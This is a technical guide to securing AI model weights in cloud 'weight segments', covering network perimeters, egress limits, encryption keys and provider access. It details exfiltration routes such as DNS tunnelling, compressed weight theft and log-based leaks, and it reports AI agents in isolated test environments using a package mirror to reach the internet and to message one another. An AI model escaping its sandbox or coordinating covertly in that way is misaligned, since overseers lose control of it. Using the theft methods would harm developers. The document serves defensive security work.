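Azure's Network Security Perimeter controls public traffic. The customer groups storage accounts and key vaults, which can then communicate with each other but need explicit rules for public traffic to or from anything else. Each resource starts in a "transition" mode for studying existing traffic, and an administrator has to switch it to "enforced". The perimeter logs traffic from private endpoints but doesn't restrict it, so the customer still has to control who creates them. It also doesn't work with Azure Backup for storage accounts, so a developer that backs up checkpoints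 this way needs another method.

On Google Cloud, Private Service Connect provides a private address for a bundle of Google services. The `all-apis` bundle includes most of them, and `vpc-sc` includes only those that support VPC Service Controls. Neither bundle limits whose data a machine can reach, so that requires a second product, VPC Service Controls, which draws a perimeter around chosen projects. A machine inside can't read or write a bucket outside, and a copy between two buckets fails if either is outside. By default, stolen credentials can't be used from the internet to reach data inside the perimeter, even if the bucket's permissions are too loose.

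The perimeter covers only Google's own services. Google Cloud says the perimeter doesn't block third-party services on the internet or fully control metadata, such as bucket names. Google Cloud's *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter for a Virtual Private Cloud* therefore tells customers to deny outside traffic with network rules as well. For Google services that perimeters don't support, Google Cloud's *Private Google Access with VPC Service Controls* suggests the broader bundle with extra rules about which services machines may call. A weight segment should exclude these unsupported services if possible.

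| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private path | Private endpoint | Gateway endpoint, or interface endpoint using PrivateLink | Private Service Connect endpoint |
| What it reaches by default | One storage account | Any bucket the caller's credentials allow | Any data in the bundle that the caller's credentials allow |
| What narrows it | Bans on service endpoints and on private endpoints to outsiders | Endpoint policy on identities and resources | Service perimeter |
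| What closes the public path | Disabled public access, and Network Security Perimeter in enforced mode | Bucket policy that requires the segment's endpoint | Service perimeter |

Google's design is probably the easiest to configure correctly for storage, because one perimeter covers both the private and the public path. AWS gives finer control, but its endpoints are unrestricted by default, so the customer has to add the limits.

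### Name lookups, package mirrors and telemetry

A server can send data out just by looking up domain names. To find a website's address, the provider's name server queries a server that belongs to the domain's owner. A thief who owns a domain can have a compromised machine put pieces of a file into the names it looks up, then read them from the queries that reach the thief's server. The security company Tracebit mentions this as a way to get data out of an AWS network. AWS's ordinary firewall rules, called security groups, don't stop it because they don't filter traffic to AWS's built-in name server.

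This route is slow, but not slow enough to ignore. If each name carries 150 bytes of data and AWS accepts 1,024 lookups per second from each network interface, one server would need about five months to send 2 terabytes, and a hundred servers a day and a half. The customer can prevent this with a name-filtering service, such as AWS's DNS Firewall, that answers only for the few names the segment uses.

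Package mirrors are harder to secure because researchers depend on them. A mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages so that other machines don't have to download them from the internet. Many mirrors fetch packages on demand, so they have the internet access that the other machines lack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents in isolated test environments made the company's mirror send internet requests for them and wrote files to it to communicate with one another. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent a single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

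A weight segment can keep a package mirror if the mirror has no internet access. A separate machine outside the segment downloads packages, checks them and passes approved versions to the mirror. Servers in the segment can read from the mirror but not write to it. Researchers will have to wait for new packages, so the company should staff the approval job well enough that researchers don't look for ways around it.

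Telemetry is the logs, measurements and crash reports that machines send to the people who maintain them. A crash report may include a copy of the machine's memory, which on an inference server holds weights. The segment's operators should either turn these copies off or store them as carefully as checkpoints. Microsoft advises customers to send logs from services inside its Network Security Perimeter to a destination in the same perimeter. The separate log account can be in that perimeter and still have different administrators. It should also have a daily size limit, because reviewers won't notice a checkpoint among several hundred gigabytes of logs.

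A provider's managed services can also send data out. The security company Upwind found that an intruder could get AgentCore, an AWS service for building AI agents, to send data out in requests from AWS's own infrastructure, where the customer's network rules don't apply. AWS regarded the requests as a standard part of a sign-in protocol and was considering an extra control. The customer's best protection is to disable every managed service the segment doesn't need.

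### How long a checkpoint takes to leave

Even after closing all these paths, the developer has to let the model's answers out. A limit on outgoing data makes that remaining path too slow for theft. The arithmetic is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second.

The example checkpoint is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 gigabits per second, copying it out takes 160 seconds, before anyone could respond to an alarm. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish in one night. At 10 megabits per second it takes 18.5 days.

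A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file first. Companies usually compress a model so that it still runs quickly, which limits them to making it about four times smaller. A thief can compress it further and repair it after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compression of 16 to 100 times. The method groups similar weights, replaces each group with an entry from a shared codebook, and later restores much of the lost quality with extra training.

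| Version of the checkpoint | Size | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As saved | 2 TB | 160 seconds | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 40 seconds | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days |
| 16 times smaller | 125 GB | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 1.6 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The evidence is better for the third row than for the fourth. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter and lost only 1.6 percent of accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The repair training used 1 billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01 percent of what the original developers used. A 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter with much less repair training, scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with about 70 for the original. The 100-fold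 figure relies partly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. That suggests large models may compress especially well, but it doesn't show that such a model would still work. A cautious developer should plan for 125 gigabytes and treat 20 as possible.

A thief who splits the file can also get around limits set on each server. If each of 100 inference servers may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 1 gigabit per second, which cuts the time from 18.5 days to 4.4 hours. The thief can also send the pieces to many destinations, to stay below an alarm threshold set for each one, or send them over many weeks. The limit should therefore apply to the segment's total outgoing traffic, and the developer should count bytes by day and month as well as by second.

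The limit belongs in the gateway subnet, where data leaves the network. It can't apply between servers and storage, because a server has to load 2 terabytes in minutes. It also doesn't slow copies that the provider makes from one storage account to another, so the deny policies described earlier have to block those.

### What the limit must let through

A limit on outgoing data is only useful if normal traffic fits under it. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives 10 pages of 500 words a day. That is about 30 kilobytes of text, so a service with a million users sends 30 gigabytes a day, or 2.8 megabits per second on average. A limit of 10 megabits per second would leave room for busy hours.

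But traffic running at that limit all day adds up to 108 gigabytes, and users need only 30. A thief could use the other 78 to take the 125-gigabyte version in less than two days. If the developer adds a daily quota of 40 gigabytes, only 10 are spare, and the same theft takes nearly two weeks. A thief could go faster by blocking real answers to make room, but users would complain.

Images make this much harder. If each of the million users also receives one 1-megabyte image a day, the service sends more than a terabyte daily, and the quota has to allow as much data as the whole uncompressed checkpoint every two days. A text service with 100 million users has the same problem. A very large service could divide its servers into smaller groups with separate quotas, but an intruder who controls all the groups can use their combined quota.

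Compressing the answers before they leave would allow a lower limit. Text written by one language model compresses well because another language model can predict it accurately. Common compression software shrinks text to about a third of its size, while methods based on a language model can reach about a tenth. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, doubled the compression of model-written text by adapting the compressing model to the text's subject. At one tenth, the 30 gigabytes of daily answers would shrink to 3, and sending out the 125-gigabyte checkpoint under a 3-gigabyte daily quota would take about six weeks.

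For this to work, a machine outside the limit has to run a smaller, less secret model to expand the answers, which adds cost and delay to every reply. Rinberg and colleagues also tried having a small Claude model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only the ten answers had to be sent. Of the problems that only the large model had solved, this fixed 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. But on several tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten answers often carried little of the large model's knowledge. Ordinary compression of complete answers seems a more practical basis for a limit.

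The developer can slow theft further by checking that everything leaving the gateway is a normal answer in a normal format. A thief then has to hide the weights inside text or images sent to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues estimate the time as

days = compressed size ÷ (data per user per day × accounts × share usable for hiding).

A thief with 10,000 fake accounts who can hide data in a tenth of each answer would collect 30 megabytes a day from text alone, and would need 667 days to copy even the 20-gigabyte version of the weights. Adding one image per account per day cuts that to 19 days. If the developer has a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief has about a 0.1 percent chance of finishing unnoticed with text alone and about an 82 percent chance with images. The one-percent and one-tenth figures are only illustrations, but the difference between text and images is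 so large that a developer might reasonably serve them from separate segments.

### The network between accelerators

In a training cluster, accelerators exchange their results over a separate high-speed network. A server with eight accelerators often has a 400-gigabit port for each, and together those ports could move the whole checkpoint in five seconds. The network uses remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without going through either operating system. Firewall software on the server therefore never handles this data.

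The virtual network's rules may not cover traffic on the fast network that connects a cluster's machines. On Azure's InfiniBand clusters, the customer's firewall rules apply to the ordinary network connection, and partition keys separate customers on the InfiniBand one. Each port has a list of keys and rejects packets that carry any other key. The provider runs the subnet manager, the program that assigns the keys. On AWS, the customer's security groups do apply to the equivalent, Elastic Fabric Adapter, although a cluster needs a rule that allows all traffic among its own members. Google Cloud puts this traffic on special virtual networks that support fewer kinds of firewall rule.

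A machine in the wrong partition could receive weights at full speed without going through the gateway or counting against its quota. The developer should reserve the whole cluster for the segment, keep the company's other workloads off it, and ask the provider in writing how it separates the cluster from its neighbours. The developer can also start a similar machine in another of its own accounts and check that it can't reach the cluster. This checks only one pair of machines on one day, but it is still useful because few customers will be allowed to inspect the switches.

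### Who enforces each rule

The customer writes nearly all these rules, and the provider's software carries out nearly all of them.

| Rule | What enforces it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet route, and firewall rules | Virtual-network software on the provider's hosts and network cards | Provider |
| Private addresses and names | The provider's network and name service | Provider |
| Refusal of public requests | The storage or key service | Provider |
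| Endpoint policies and service perimeters | The endpoint, or the service that receives the request | Provider |
| Accelerator partitions | The subnet manager, switches and network cards | Provider |
| Limit on outgoing bytes | The gateway proxy | Customer, on a rented machine |

Rizvi writes in *The Truth about VPC Security Controls* that each Google service has to enforce Google's perimeters by keeping a project's data within the permitted projects. Enforcement therefore depends on many programs that different teams maintain, which is why Google has a list of services that don't support perimeters.

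Tracebit found a way for data to escape even though AWS enforced the endpoint policy. An intruder inside a restricted network could send requests to a database table in their own AWS account. The policy blocked every request, but AWS recorded each refusal in that account's activity log, and each record could include up to a kilobyte of text the intruder had chosen. Stealing the example checkpoint this way would have taken about two billion requests, so an intruder would more likely have used it to steal keys and passwords. A victim that hadn't switched on logging for database requests might have had no record of them.

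Tracebit reported the problem in June 2024, and AWS fixed it that September by no longer sending these records to either account. Customers didn't have to do anything. Before the fix, they could have been exposed even with every available network control set correctly. CosmosEscape, a flaw in Azure's Cosmos DB database service, affected network-isolated accounts.

The byte limit is the main exception, because the customer can write and test the proxy. But the proxy runs on the provider's machine, and the provider's network controls whether traffic must pass through it. A bandwidth limit built into the cabling, like the one in the SL5 standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, wouldn't depend on that software. However, a customer can't install one in a hyperscaler's building without the provider's help.

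## Encrypting checkpoints and controlling the keys

If a flaw in the provider's software lets a thief bypass the segment's account and network rules, encryption can still protect the weights, as long as the thief gets only ciphertext. Whether the thief gets only ciphertext depends on which machine decrypts the weights and who can instruct it to do so.

### Envelope encryption, step by step

Cloud storage uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a root key encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The root key stays in a key service, often on a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

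The key service handles only the small data keys because it isn't built for large files. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 64 kibibytes per request, so encrypting the 2-terabyte checkpoint directly with a root key would take about 30 million requests.

Suppose the developer splits the checkpoint into 500 files of 4 gigabytes each, called shards, and stores them in S3. AWS describes what happens when a training cluster saves one:

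1. The cluster sends the readable shard to S3 over an encrypted connection.
2. S3 asks AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) for a data key.
3. KMS generates one, wraps a copy with the root key, and returns both the readable and the wrapped version.
4. S3 encrypts the shard, deletes the readable data key from its memory, and stores the wrapped one with the ciphertext.

Later, an inference server reads the shard:

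1. The server asks S3 for the file.
2. S3 sends the wrapped data key to KMS in an unwrap request, which AWS calls `Decrypt`.
3. KMS checks the permissions on the root key, unwraps the data key and returns it to S3.
4. S3 decrypts the shard and sends it to the server.

In server-side encryption with KMS, the root key never leaves KMS, but S3 receives the data key and handles the readable weights when it encrypts and decrypts the checkpoint. A customer who manages the root key can decide who may use it, see the requests in a log, and disable the key, but S3 still does the decryption.

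### Who can read the weights under five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who controls the root key | Does the storage service handle readable weights? | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider | Yes | Protection against stolen disks |
| Customer-managed key | The customer, in the provider's shared key service | Yes | Permissions, a log and an off switch |
| Dedicated HSM | The customer, on hardware reserved for it | Yes | Fewer people who could reach the root key |
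| Root key outside the provider | The customer or a partner it chooses | Yes, whenever the outside key manager approves | A log and an off switch that the provider doesn't run |
| Client-side encryption | The customer, in any of the places above | No | Storage that holds only ciphertext |

None of the five hides the weights in a server's memory from the provider's hypervisor.

A customer-managed key controls access by individual readers on AWS but not on Azure. On AWS, anyone reading a file needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file, so a mistake in the bucket's settings doesn't expose the weights by itself. Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption* explains that the customer's key wraps a single key for the whole storage account. The storage service unwraps it using an identity assigned to that account, so individual readers need no key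 permission. The customer can use the key only to lock the entire account, so checkpoints should have a storage account to themselves. An administrator can also switch the account back to Microsoft-managed keys, so the segment should use Azure's built-in policy requiring customer-managed ones.

A dedicated HSM, such as Azure's Managed HSM, mainly protects the root key. According to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*, no Microsoft operator can read its keys, even with physical access to the host. Recovering the HSM requires several key pairs that the customer keeps offline, so no single person can do it. Managed HSM's permissions are also separate from Azure's ordinary roles, so an intruder who becomes owner of every subscription, as Storm-0501 did, wouldn't automatically gain permission to use the root key. But Storm-0501 read its victim's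 files with the storage account's access keys. Even if a Managed HSM had held the root key, the storage service would have decrypted the files for those requests as usual, and the attackers wouldn't have needed access to the HSM.

Keeping the root key outside the provider adds a second layer of encryption. AWS's *External key stores* describes how KMS encrypts a data key with its own key material, then sends the result to the customer's key manager, which encrypts it again. To decrypt the data key, the customer's key manager removes the outer layer and KMS removes the inner one, so neither can decrypt it alone. The customer's key manager never receives the unencrypted data key, but S3 does, because KMS sends it there after decryption.

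This arrangement is most useful for checkpoints that nobody is loading. If a government orders the provider to hand over an archived checkpoint, or an employee copies the disks, the ciphertext is unreadable unless the outside key manager approves a request to decrypt it. When a model is in daily use, the key manager approves such requests all the time, and one made on a thief's behalf may look like any other.

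AWS warns that for most customers, the added risk of outages and delays from keeping the root key outside AWS will exceed the perceived security benefit. Microsoft presents external keys as a way to meet regulations and recommends Managed HSM for most workloads. Both companies would prefer customers to use the companies' key services, but they are right that an external root key adds little while the storage service is constantly decrypting files. AWS suggests a cheaper substitute, in which the customer generates the root key, imports a copy into KMS and sets that copy to expire soon afterwards. AWS holds the key until the copy expires, after which only the customer has it.

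Only client-side encryption keeps readable weights away from the storage service, so that a flaw in that service exposes nothing readable. The training cluster generates a data key for each shard, encrypts the shard, has a key service wrap the data key, and uploads only the ciphertext and the wrapped key.

The provider may still be able to decrypt the file if it also runs the key management service (KMS), because one part of the company has the ciphertext and another can unwrap the data keys. A storage employee couldn't do this alone, but an order to the whole company might cover both parts. An external key store only partly solves this, since the readable data key still passes through KMS. To avoid that, the developer's servers would have to contact the outside key manager directly. The key manager could also require attestation, which is signed evidence of what a server is running, before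 releasing a key.

Encryption takes some computing power. If one processor core encrypts 2 gigabytes per second, 64 machines using 16 cores each could encrypt the whole checkpoint in about a second. An inference server with 16 cores would need about a minute to decrypt it. Downloading the checkpoint at 100 gigabits per second takes longer, 160 seconds, and the server can decrypt while it downloads. Managed AI services that expect to read the weights from storage may not work with files encrypted this way.

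Another, less obvious drawback is that the keys are small enough to get past a limit on outgoing data. Each data key is 32 bytes, so the keys to all 500 shards total 16 kilobytes. A limit that holds up the 2-terabyte checkpoint for weeks would let them through in about a hundredth of a second. A thief who already has the ciphertext, perhaps from a backup, needs only these keys to decrypt the checkpoint. The developer therefore still has to guard the encrypted files as carefully as before.

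If a segment holds weights worth stealing, client-side encryption is probably worth the engineering effort, with the root key in a separate account or tenant that the storage administrators don't control. Keeping the root key outside the provider's cloud makes the most sense for archived checkpoints, or for developers who worry about governments acting through the provider.

Product names can obscure these differences. "Bring your own key" and Google Cloud's "customer-supplied" keys are both server-side encryption. The first usually means importing a copy of a root key into the provider's key service, while customer-supplied keys go to the storage service itself.

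### Comparing the providers' key services

| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key service | Key Vault | KMS | Cloud KMS |
| Dedicated hardware | Managed HSM | CloudHSM key store | Single-tenant Cloud HSM |
| Root key outside the provider | External key management for Managed HSM, in preview since July 2026 | External key store, since November 2022 | Cloud External Key Manager |
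| Time the outside key manager has to answer | 250 milliseconds | 250 milliseconds | 150 milliseconds |
| Limit on requests to the outside key | Rarely matters for storage, which caches the account key | 1,800 per second for each key store by default | Set for each project and always enforced |

Azure's external key management option is the least mature, and customers have to ask their Microsoft account team to turn it on. Fortanix, which sells key managers, says support for Azure services starts with Blob Storage, where checkpoints are usually stored.

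The time limits come partly from other vendors' manuals. Securosys gives the figure for Azure, and Futurex's *Cloud key management* gives it as a target for AWS. AWS advises choosing a region with a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less to the key manager. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* sets the 150-millisecond limit, so the key manager effectively has to be near the data.

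With Key Access Justifications, Google Cloud also generates a reason code for every operation on an enrolled key, and the customer can refuse operations with certain codes, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* lists codes for support that the customer requested, work that Google started itself, and third-party data requests, which would presumably include a government's order. A developer whose key manager refuses third-party data requests has a say in how Google answers such an order.

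In practice, refusing codes is awkward. When a technical problem prevents a more precise label, `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` can cover an automated process, support the customer asked for, or support Google started on its own, according to Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes*. Google recommends allowing this code to avoid outages. A customer whose workload depends on a service without full support for the feature must also allow unspecified reasons, according to Google Cloud's *Supported services*. Refusing work that Google starts itself also makes it harder for Google to recover from an outage.

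Google's own software writes the codes. They can help the customer control routine staff access and legal requests that Google labels correctly, but they are weak evidence that a request is legitimate, because an insider or a flaw can make an improper request look normal. A weight segment should use only fully supported services and refuse third-party requests. It could also refuse work that Google starts, if the developer can tolerate longer outages.

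### Loading 500 shards on 64 servers

Suppose 64 inference servers each load the whole checkpoint. Each has to read all 500 shards, and each shard has its own data key, so without caching the key service receives

64 servers × 500 shards = 32,000 unwrap requests.

| Key service | Requests per second | Least time for 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS in Northern Virginia | 100,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| AWS KMS at its lowest default limit | 10,000 | 3.2 seconds |
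| AWS external key store | 1,800 | 18 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM, 256-bit AES key | 2,200 | 15 seconds |
| Azure Managed HSM, 4,096-bit RSA key | 160 | 3.3 minutes |
| Azure Key Vault, 2,048-bit RSA key in an HSM | 200 | 2.7 minutes |

The AWS figures are default limits from AWS's *Request quotas*. Microsoft measured the Managed HSM figures with one of the service's three hardware partitions running, and all three may be up to three times faster. The Key Vault figure comes from Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault service limits*. The Azure rows matter only if the developer encrypts shards on its own machines, because Azure Storage caches its account key and calls the key service only a few times an hour.

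The requests average about 200 per second over a 160-second download, which most of the services in the table can handle. But S3 contacts KMS for every request to read an encrypted file, and download programs often fetch large files in pieces. With 100-megabyte pieces, each shard takes 40 requests, and the total rises to 1.28 million, or 8,000 per second. An external key store that handles 1,800 requests per second would stretch the load to about 12 minutes. The developer should count actual requests in a trial run before choosing a service.

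Google Cloud is also stricter with external keys. Since February 2026 it has let most requests exceed their limits when it has spare capacity, but it always enforces the limits on requests that use external keys.

With client-side encryption, one program can fetch each data key once and pass it to all 64 servers, which cuts requests to 500. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* recommends this for secrets that many machines need. But the program then holds every data key in memory, and the key service's log no longer shows which servers read the weights.

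### What a theft looks like in the key log

AWS includes the name of the file in the log entry for each unwrap request, along with the identity that made it. If every server fetches each shard in a single request, the log might show these patterns:

| What happened | Unwrap requests | What else the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 64 servers load the checkpoint | 32,000 | Each shard 64 times, soon after an approved start |
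| One server restarts | 500 | Each shard once, from that server |
| A thief copies the checkpoint with a server's credentials | 500 | Each shard once, apparently from that server |
| An administrator copies the checkpoint | 500 | Each shard once, from an identity that doesn't normally read weights |

An alarm based on the number of requests would probably miss both thefts, because 500 extra requests are less than 2 percent of a normal load. An alarm for any unfamiliar identity would easily catch the fourth pattern. The theft in the third row looks like a restart, so the security team has to compare each set of 500 requests with the pipeline's record of server starts. The team also needs the storage and network logs, because the key log doesn't show where the data went.

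With caching, the KMS log can record even less. AWS offers "bucket keys", which S3 holds for a limited time and uses to make data keys for the files in a bucket, so it contacts KMS less often. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says this can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent. But the log then names the bucket instead of the file, and while S3 holds the key, later requests don't reach KMS or trigger a new check of the root key's policy.

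S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, but it counts callers with the same role and restrictions as one requester. If all 64 servers share a role, loading the checkpoint might add only one entry to the log, and a thief who uses that role shortly afterwards might add none. Bucket keys also prevent the developer from limiting a server's key permission to one checkpoint by file name. AWS designed them for workloads that read millions or billions of files, so a bucket with a few thousand shards can do without them.

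On Azure, the developer can learn very little about storage reads from the key log, because the storage service makes only a few calls an hour to the key vault whether someone reads one shard or all 500. To track reads, the developer has to rely on the storage account's own log or use client-side encryption, which sends each server's request for a data key to the vault.

### When the outside key is unavailable

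Disconnecting a key held outside the cloud is the developer's strongest way to cut off access to encrypted checkpoints. On AWS, disconnecting an external key store makes every root key in it unusable, so S3 can't unwrap a data key until the customer reconnects the store. On Google Cloud, reads and writes of the protected data can also fail.

An accident has the same effect. Google promises 99.9 percent availability for its side of the External Key Manager, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Failures of the customer's own key manager add to that downtime. Google recommends running at least two independent copies of the key manager, with at least three machines each, so keeping one root key available can take six machines and a team to run them.

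A key manager outage would disrupt training most, because each save to encrypted storage needs new data keys. If the outage lasts an hour, the cluster can't save during that time, and a hardware fault near the end could destroy an hour's work. Inference servers that have already loaded the weights keep running, but a server that crashes during the outage can't reload them.

Client-side encryption can make saving checkpoints more reliable if the root key is an RSA key pair. The public key wraps (encrypts) the data keys, and only the private key can unwrap them. Microsoft recommends that programs keep a copy of the public key and wrap data keys locally. The training cluster could then keep saving checkpoints while the key service is down, and it wouldn't need permission to decrypt older ones. After a crash, it would need temporary permission to unwrap the latest checkpoint's data key.

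Disabling a customer-managed key on Azure blocks every user from reading, writing or copying stored files. Microsoft lists the blocked operations and says that others may continue. Deleting a file isn't on the list, so an intruder who can no longer read the checkpoints may still be able to destroy them.

### Rotation, backups and deletion

Rotating a root key replaces it with a new version but doesn't re-encrypt the checkpoint. On Azure, the storage service wraps the same account key with the new version, which is quick and causes no downtime. The service checks for new versions only once a day, so the customer should wait 24 hours before disabling the old one.

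Rotating a root key limits how much data depends on one version of it, but it doesn't help if someone has stolen the data keys, because those keys still open the same shards. The developer then has to decrypt each shard, encrypt it with a new data key and delete the old ciphertext. Re-encrypting 2 terabytes takes a few minutes. This protects only copies the thief hasn't taken yet, and backups must be re-encrypted too.

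The developer also has to decide whether a checkpoint and its backup should share a root key. If they do, the developer can lock both by disabling one key, but losing that key makes both unrecoverable. A separate root key for the backup removes that risk, as long as the emergency plan includes disabling both keys. The developer must back up the root keys too. A key backup from Azure Key Vault works only in the same subscription and geographic area, so it doesn't help a developer that loses the whole subscription. With an outside key manager, the developer is responsible for all copies of the key, and neither AWS nor Google can recover the data if every copy is lost.

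Deleting a root key quickly makes every shard under it unreadable, including forgotten copies in storage. An intruder could therefore delete the key to lock the customer out of the weights. Azure requires soft delete and purge protection for storage keys, so a deleted key stays recoverable for a set period. AWS and Google Cloud schedule the deletion for a later date, which gives the customer time to cancel it. An alarm should go off as soon as anyone schedules a deletion.

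Keeping a key in an outside key manager doesn't remove this danger on Google Cloud, because decrypting the data also requires key material that Google holds. If someone destroys Google's key material, Google Cloud can't decrypt the data even if the outside manager still has its key. The people who can delete a key should therefore be different from those who use it, and each deletion should require a second approval.

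### What revoking a key cannot undo

Disabling a root key stops the key service from unwrapping more data keys but doesn't affect those already unwrapped. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual machine. AWS's hardware keeps the disk's data key for as long as the disk is attached, so the machine can still read the disk after the customer disables the root key. If someone then detaches the disk, trying to attach it again will fail.

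An inference server with the weights in memory doesn't need a key, so if an intruder controls one, the developer has to cut its network connection or shut it down. Disabling the root key is still a sensible early step, because it stops the intruder from opening other checkpoints and doesn't interrupt servers already answering users. In a training cluster, it also stops new saves that use server-side encryption, so the developer should decide beforehand who may disable the key and how long the run can continue without saving.

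Revocation also works against a thief who has copied only ciphertext and wrapped data keys, if the developer acts before the thief gets those keys unwrapped. Once the thief has a readable copy, no change to any key will affect it.

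## What the provider's staff and control plane can reach

A hyperscaler could take an unencrypted copy of the weights more easily than any outsider, because it owns the machines that decrypt them. Most of its employees couldn't do this and have no reason to try. But a cloud needs constant repair, and the people and programs that repair it work on the same hosts, disks and services that hold the weights.

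### Eight routes to the checkpoint

| Route | What it could expose | Would the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host administration | The memory of every virtual machine on the host | Probably not |
| Management controllers and firmware | The whole server, from below the hypervisor | A restart, but rarely a change to firmware |
| Agents inside the virtual machine | Anything the machine's administrator can read | Usually, if the command goes through the customer's account |
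| Storage and key operations | Readable files, unless the customer encrypted them before upload | Some staff access on Google Cloud, key requests on AWS, very little on Azure |
| Support sessions | Whatever the engineer opens during the repair | Usually on Azure and Google Cloud, if the customer has turned on the right product |
| Software updates | Everything the updated software handles | No |
| Physical access | Memory, disks and the connections between chips | At most an unexplained outage |
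| Legal orders | Whatever the provider is able to retrieve | Not if the order forbids the provider to tell |

Copying a running machine's memory is routine in a cloud. During maintenance, Google Cloud moves many virtual machines to other hosts without stopping them, by copying their memory across its network. Virtual machines with GPUs have to stop instead, so this feature doesn't normally copy an accelerator's memory. But weights usually pass through a server's main memory on the way to its accelerators, and a modified hypervisor could collect them there. In the earlier example, each of the 64 inference servers loads the whole checkpoint, so a thief would need to tamper with only one host. The thief could then send the copy out over the provider's management network, where the developer's limit on outgoing data doesn't apply.

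Management controllers have had serious flaws. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass in MegaRAC to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. MegaRAC is controller firmware that several server makers use. If an intruder restarted the server, the developer would notice, but the restart would look like an ordinary hardware fault.

All three providers also supply agents, small programs that run inside the customer's virtual machine with administrator rights and execute commands from the control plane. Azure's Run Command, which Storm-2949 used, depends on one. The customer's activity log records commands sent through the customer's account, but a command that someone inserts further back in the provider's systems may leave a trace only on the machine itself. The developer can build server images without most of these agents. Doing so removes some backup and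 monitoring features, but a segment that replaces broken servers instead of repairing them hardly needs them.

Software updates probably give a provider's staff their widest reach. Engineers rarely log in to individual hosts. They change code, and a deployment system installs it on thousands of machines, so someone who gets a harmful change through review can reach far more than someone with a key to the server room. The customer doesn't approve these updates and doesn't see most of them. When a developer asks a provider how many employees can open customer data, it should also ask how many people must approve a change to the hypervisor or the storage service, and whether an emergency procedure lets anyone skip that approval.

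### Asking the customer first

Customers have more control over support sessions than over the provider's other routes to their data. On Azure, Customer Lockbox asks for the customer's permission before a Microsoft engineer opens the customer's data. Microsoft emails each request to either the subscription's owner, a Global Administrator, or someone with the narrower Customer Lockbox Approver role. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Lockbox covers most of the important Azure services, including virtual machines, Azure Storage and Azure OpenAI. A Global Administrator has to turn it on for the whole tenant, because it can't cover a single subscription.

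Lockbox doesn't fully fit the administrator roles recommended earlier. It ignores roles assigned on a management group, so the approver needs a role on the segment's own subscription. If that role is temporary, the approver has to activate it before granting the request, or the engineer's access will fail. Someone should test the approval process before an outage.

Microsoft's staff can also reach data without a Lockbox request in some cases. Microsoft exempts emergencies that fall outside its standard procedures, such as a major outage or a security incident that needs immediate action. Directions on Microsoft also lists accidental exposure during other work and outside legal demands. These exceptions make sense for a company trying to restore a broken service, but because of them, a Lockbox log that shows no requests doesn't prove that nobody opened the data. Microsoft's *Azure for secure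 worldwide public sector cloud adoption* says support rarely requires access to customers' data, and promises to report a breach within 72 hours of Microsoft declaring an incident. That declaration could come months after a theft.

According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency documentation*, Access Transparency logs what Google's personnel do with customer data, while a separate product, Access Approval, lets the customer accept or refuse their access. Google lists four reasons its staff might need access: the customer asked for support, something has broken, a third party has made a legal request, or Google has started a review itself.

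Access Transparency has exceptions too. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, Google doesn't log access when the law forbids it to notify the customer. It also doesn't log access to resource names, such as storage bucket names, or queries that don't target customer data, such as a query for the average record size across many customers. If the customer has given a Google employee an ordinary role, that person's activity goes to the normal audit logs instead, and only if the customer has turned them on.

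For a weight segment, the most important gap in Access Transparency is that it doesn't log access by Google's standard automated systems and code. Google Cloud relies on code authorisation and security reviews to control these systems. Logging every automated read would be useless, since the storage service reads customers' files all day. But if an insider got a program that copies files through review, its access would leave no Access Transparency entry. The logs are therefore good evidence about employees who open files by hand, but much weaker evidence about the control plane.

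AWS has no close equivalent of Lockbox for the whole cloud. Its support staff work partly through a service-linked role in the customer's account, which is supposed to let them see settings but not data. In December 2021 AWS mistakenly added permission to read S3 files to that role's policy, then removed it within about a day and said nobody had used it. Service control policies don't restrict service-linked roles, so the customer's deny rules would not have helped. Encrypting the files with a customer-managed key probably would have, since the role would also have needed permission to use the key.

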